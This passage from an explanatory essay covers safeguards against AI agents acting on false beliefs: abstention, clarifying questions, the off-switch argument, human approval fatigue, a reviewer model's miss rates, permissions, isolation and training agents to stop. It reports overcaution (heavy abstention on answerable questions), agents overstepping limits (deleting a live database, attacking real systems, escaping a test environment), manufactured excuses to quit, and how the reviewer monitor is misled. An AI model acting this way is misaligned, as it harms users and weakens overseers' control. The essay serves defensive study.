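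Researchers changed activations inside Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence caused the abstentions. Pushing the activations toward the pattern typical of low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing them the other way reduced this to 7.0%. About two thirds of the effect came through changes in the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, rather than in how it used those probabilities.

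Both results can be true, because confidence can influence whether a model answers even if the model doesn't adjust its threshold to the stakes. GPT-4o's tipping point of 77% would be right if a mistake were about 3.3 times as bad as a correct answer was good, but the prompt included no such ratio, only the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. An agent that used the same tipping point for every action would decline to make many harmless guesses and still delete orders_2 at 95% confidence.

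The form of the instruction may matter too. Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain below a stated percentage, and found that the models used their confidence to follow this rule, though Gemma did so only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings. Wang and colleagues gave the model a penalty, from which it had to work out the percentage. The two studies used different models, questions and measures of confidence, so it would be useful to test the same models with both kinds of instruction.

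A model that abstains more when it is unsure can still be bad at choosing when to abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) first had four models answer every question, then let them abstain. All four abstained more often on questions they had got wrong, but by very different margins. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o abstained on 84.6% of those it had got wrong and on 65.1% of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 16.9% and 14.1%, so it still answered most of the questions it had got wrong.

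## Safeguards against action on unwarranted beliefs

A rule against acting below 99.9% confidence won't stop an agent that is wrongly 99.95% confident, or one that never compares its confidence with the threshold. Safeguards differ mainly in what they depend on. Some work only if the agent has doubts, and others depend on a person or a second model reviewing its actions beforehand. Permissions, isolation and reversible operations limit the damage whatever the agent believes. Training is meant to make unwarranted confidence rarer.

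### Relying on the agent's own doubt

The simplest safeguard is to let an agent decline when it is unsure. This can prevent a lot of useful work, as when GPT-4o abstained on 65% of the factual questions it had earlier answered correctly. If the agent is unsure what the user wants, asking is usually better.

Matsnev tested a prompt that makes an agent separate two kinds of doubt. At each step, the agent rates its confidence in its next action and how much the user has left unsaid, from 0 (only one reading is possible) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the second rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks. For example, a household robot might be told only to "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about one of these tasks received the full request.

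The results were much better than for agents that gave a single confidence rating. Agents were scored on whether they asked at the right times, with a score of 1 for asking about every vague request and no others. Averaged over five models, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks. But results varied widely around these averages. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the vague requests, and 94% of its questions were about vague ones. On shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the vague requests, and just 27% of its questions were about vague ones. Half of all the requests were vague, so asking at random would have raised that 27% to about 50%.

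The choice of cut-off also matters a lot. When Matsnev raised it from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of vague household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 62% to 4%.

The extra self-assessment lowered average task success by less than two percentage points. In runs that failed only with the new prompt, Matsnev often found the agent debating at length whether the request was clear, then giving little thought to the action. Some models changed much more than the average. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked for clarification on 93% of the vague household requests but also on many clear ones, and its success rate fell from 54% to 23%. GLM-4.7 chose its questions well on the shopping tasks, and its success rate rose from 11% to 19%.

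None of this would have prevented the deletion of orders_2. The engineer named the database and clearly asked for it to be deleted, but her request contained a false statement. An agent that believes the statement has no reason to ask for clarification.

Sometimes an agent acts on a bad belief because it has no acceptable way to stop. The internal research model in the Claude incidents had lost its practice target and couldn't finish its task by any legitimate route. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction: if a failure in the environment made the task impossible, the model could end it without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. In replays that began earlier in the run, the model always ended the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When the replay began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the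 task within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option seems to work best before the agent has formed a theory about where it is.

Such an exit takes almost no effort to add, but an agent may take it too readily. Of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved a manufactured excuse to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. The exit also has to work, unlike the abort command that failed for the early version of Opus 4.6. An agent will only look for an exit if it knows it is stuck. Opus 4.7 thought it had found its target and had permission to attack it, so it had no reason to stop.

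### The off-switch argument

An agent can also let someone else decide. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, models mathematically when it should. In the model, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether a person would want it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person switch it off. The person knows the action's value to her and allows it only if that value is positive.

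Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −50 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

If it lets her decide, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Suppose a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it acts. Acting is worth U and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, the robot should let her decide, because that yields the larger of U and 0. This is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better on average than either if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

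The robot gains from asking only because it is uncertain. Suppose the action is worth +10 if the robot is right and −50 if it is wrong. A robot that is certain it is right expects 10 whether it asks or not. A robot that is 99% sure expects 9.4 from acting and 9.9 from asking, a gain of only 0.5, so it will act without asking if the question takes up time worth 1 to the person. If its real chance of being right is 80%, acting has an expected value of −2, while asking has an expected value of 7 after subtracting the person's time. So an agent has this reason to accept human control only if its confidence is roughly justified, and overconfident agents most need that control.

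People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this and showed that the robot has less reason to defer the more often the person decides badly. In the example, suppose she approves every good action but catches only a share *d* of the bad ones. Asking is then worth:

8 − 0.2 × (1 − *d*) × 50 = 10*d* − 2

She has to catch more than 20% of the bad actions for asking to be better than doing nothing.

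The model also assumes that the person knows what the robot doesn't. That is plausible for what she wants, but less so for a fact about a server. The engineer surely doesn't want to lose the shop's orders, but if she has confused orders_2 with orders_3, she will approve the deletion.

### How well people review an agent's actions

Coding agents commonly ask the user to approve each risky command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until recently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

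In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones.

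With these figures, human approval in the off-switch example is worth less than doing nothing, with an expected value of −0.64 at *d* = 13.6% and −1.5 at 5%. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces human approval. Still, such a low rate for clearly dangerous commands makes it hard to rely on routine approval.

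Fatigue also leads people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval turned off.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The two figures measure different things, since a user may reject a plan because of its style. But they suggest that an agent should save its questions for large decisions, like deleting a database. It should also put evidence in the question. Asking "This database received an order one minute ago. Delete it?" instead of "Allow this command?" gives the engineer a chance to notice her mistake.

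### Letting another model review the actions

Using a second model as the reviewer avoids the problem of human fatigue. In the study of paid testers, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and this rate didn't fall during long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. In the off-switch example, asking is worth 6.9 if the reviewer catches 89% of bad actions.

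Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews all the agent's actions except commands that only read files and edits inside the project. Edits are exempt because the user can inspect and undo those edits. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reconsiders it at length. The agent receives an explanation with any refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

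One safeguard is a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, because a reviewer that reads the agent's reasons can be persuaded by them. It treats everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

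Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real commands from its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Version | Harmless commands blocked | Overreaching commands missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick judgement, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous commands through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching commands could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

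This reviewer would probably have allowed the deletion of orders_2. The engineer had asked for it by name, and the reviewer doesn't see tool outputs, including the query result that shows a new order. Anthropic hides them because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker, and the reviewer did worse in tests that included them along with the agent's own text. But evidence against the agent's belief usually appears in tool outputs. The design is better suited to cases like PocketOS, where an agent used a credential it had found to delete something nobody had mentioned.

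Anthropic has since given the reviewer direct access to some facts. The reviewer now sees any unsaved changes to a project before a command that could discard them, and it checks whether the destination is public before code leaves the machine. A similar check for databases could count recent outside connections before any deletion.

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the actions in the three main Claude incidents, where it hadn't been in use.

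| Model | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the model did after a denial, in a few replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and met another denial |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Usually stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic thinks auto mode would have stopped the first two models but not reliably the third. It suggests that the third run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, and auto mode's reviewer is told not to block an exercise's intended work. The reviewer could therefore share the agent's mistake, because both relied on the same description of the situation. Reviewers that look for a forbidden subject don't have this weakness. Anthropic's filters for hacking requests, for example, would have stopped all three runs almost at once, because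 the prompts described an attack. But they would also have blocked the exercise, so Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests.

Auto mode did even better in an independent test of planted instructions, commissioned by Anthropic. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the reviewer stops them.

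Results from ordinary use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends isolated environments, because the reviewer may allow a risky action if the user's intention is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the surroundings. It also recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

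### Limits that hold whatever the agent believes

If the agent's account can read orders_2 but can't delete databases, the agent can't delete the shop's orders, no matter how sure it is that they are dummy data. Rules that forbid a command or require a person's approval apply before Claude Code consults the reviewing model, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Permissions can't prevent every mistake, because an agent that tidies up databases needs permission to delete some of them. The shop could limit that permission to databases that an administrator has marked as disposable.

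Narrow permissions take work to set up, and people widen them to avoid interruptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything. Auto mode therefore ignores the broadest rules. Agents may also request broader permissions than they need. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and auto mode blocked the action.

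A written statement of scope is easier to add than a permission, and it can help a lot. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude probably wouldn't have reached the internet if the prompts had clearly listed the systems in scope. But a statement in the prompt works only while the agent takes it into account. In the replays of Mythos 5, the model never stopped without a reminder of the scope, and a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. Software could repeat the reminder before every risky command, but Anthropic's replays used only one reminder each, so they don't show whether repeated reminders would keep working. A network that connects only to listed systems enforces the same scope even if the agent ignores it.

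Isolation failed in the Claude incidents because nobody had checked it. Anthropic and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet before starting, watched the logs during the runs, or read the transcripts more carefully afterwards. The people running the exercises had the same kind of unwarranted belief as the models they were testing. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and reports that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

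Even a properly sealed environment may not contain a very capable model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sealed environments also take a lot of work to maintain. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that any tool that needs the network breaks the isolation. An agent that maintains the shop's live servers can't be isolated from them.

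The shop can instead make mistakes cheaper. Suppose the agent renames orders_2 before deleting it. If the database is live, the website stops taking orders, and the engineer restores the old name within minutes at a cost of $100. If nothing breaks, the shop deletes the database a week later and still saves about $200. The action threshold for the renaming is 100 ÷ (200 + 100) = 33%, and at 95% confidence the expected gain is:

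0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $100 = $185

A belief that a database is unused can be far too weak to justify deleting it immediately but strong enough to justify renaming it first. Renaming also tests the belief, because people will usually complain if the database is still in use. The test can miss a job that runs only once a month, so the agent shouldn't treat a week without complaints as proof. Some actions have no reversible version. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it in that time.

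Another way to limit the damage is to have something other than the agent check the belief that the action depends on. The software that carries out deletions could run its own query first and refuse if the database has received an order in the past day, whatever the agent had concluded or written in its notes. Provenance tags, such as those in Cochinescu's system, could help the software reject claims supported only by the agent's inference.

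Someone has to decide in advance which fact to check for each kind of action, and the check won't help if it measures the wrong one. If the query accidentally reads yesterday's copy, the software will approve the deletion based on the same outdated data as the agent. These checks are therefore most practical for a short list of irreversible actions that many agents perform, such as deleting databases, publishing software and sending money.

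### Written norms

Developers also write down how a model should behave when it is unsure. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. They ask Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, because pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. They also ask it to be careful before concluding that a situation isn't real, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

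OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident wrong answer below every other outcome, including no answer. It recommends that agents avoid unexpected side effects, make actions easy to reverse, and pause to confirm when it is unclear whether the user would accept a consequence. This advice is close to what the action threshold implies, though neither company gives its models a numerical threshold.

Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules, because rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for especially high stakes, where predictable and testable behaviour is worth having. But a prohibition doesn't work if the agent fails to recognise the situation it covers. A rule against attacking real systems would probably not have stopped Mythos 5, which had decided that its targets were simulated. The request to consider what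 would be at stake if the situation were real is more useful here, because it applies even when the model thinks it is probably in a simulation.

A model also has to learn to follow these norms. Anthropic has experimented with training Claude on synthetic documents, including fictional stories and discussions of Claude's character, and then on example conversations. The documents can show careful thinking about a principle at greater length than a chat usually allows. Slocum and colleagues used similar documents to implant false facts and found that models applied those facts in related tasks. Even after learning a principle, a model may fail to apply it ten hours into a task it is trying to finish.

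### Training agents to stop

Rewarding honest confidence can improve calibration, but developers can also reward an agent for stopping. Anthropic does this by taking an ordinary training task and adding a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. For example, a developer could ask an agent to migrate a database whose owner has refused it access, and reward it for reporting the refusal instead of looking for another password.

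Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but worried they might make the model lazy. It trained one version with them and one without. The second version was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake, that they weren't particularly responsible for laziness, and that their absence probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

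A later experiment supports this. Anthropic continued training a mid-training copy of Mythos 5 on a wider set of tasks that teach appropriate limits. It then tested the model in 12 simulated situations designed to provoke biased reasoning, and another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Released version | 4.1 |
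| Version with more of these tasks | 2.8 |

Much of the improvement from 5.2 to 2.8 would have happened without the extra tasks, since the released version also improved. The extra tasks seem to account for 1.3 points. That is still a substantial gain, though it was measured in simulated situations and depends on a model's judgement of what counts as bias.

Developers can also remove training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on such tasks, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did. The result shows that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks, but not how much it contributed to the real Claude incidents.

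Newer models do better on the test of biased reasoning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 average 1.7 and 1.6, compared with roughly 4.5 for Opus 4.7. But in the simulated capture-the-flag exercises, Opus 5 did severe harm more often than Opus 4.7. Opus 5 may have correctly recognised the exercises as simulations, or training may have changed how it explains its actions more than the actions themselves.
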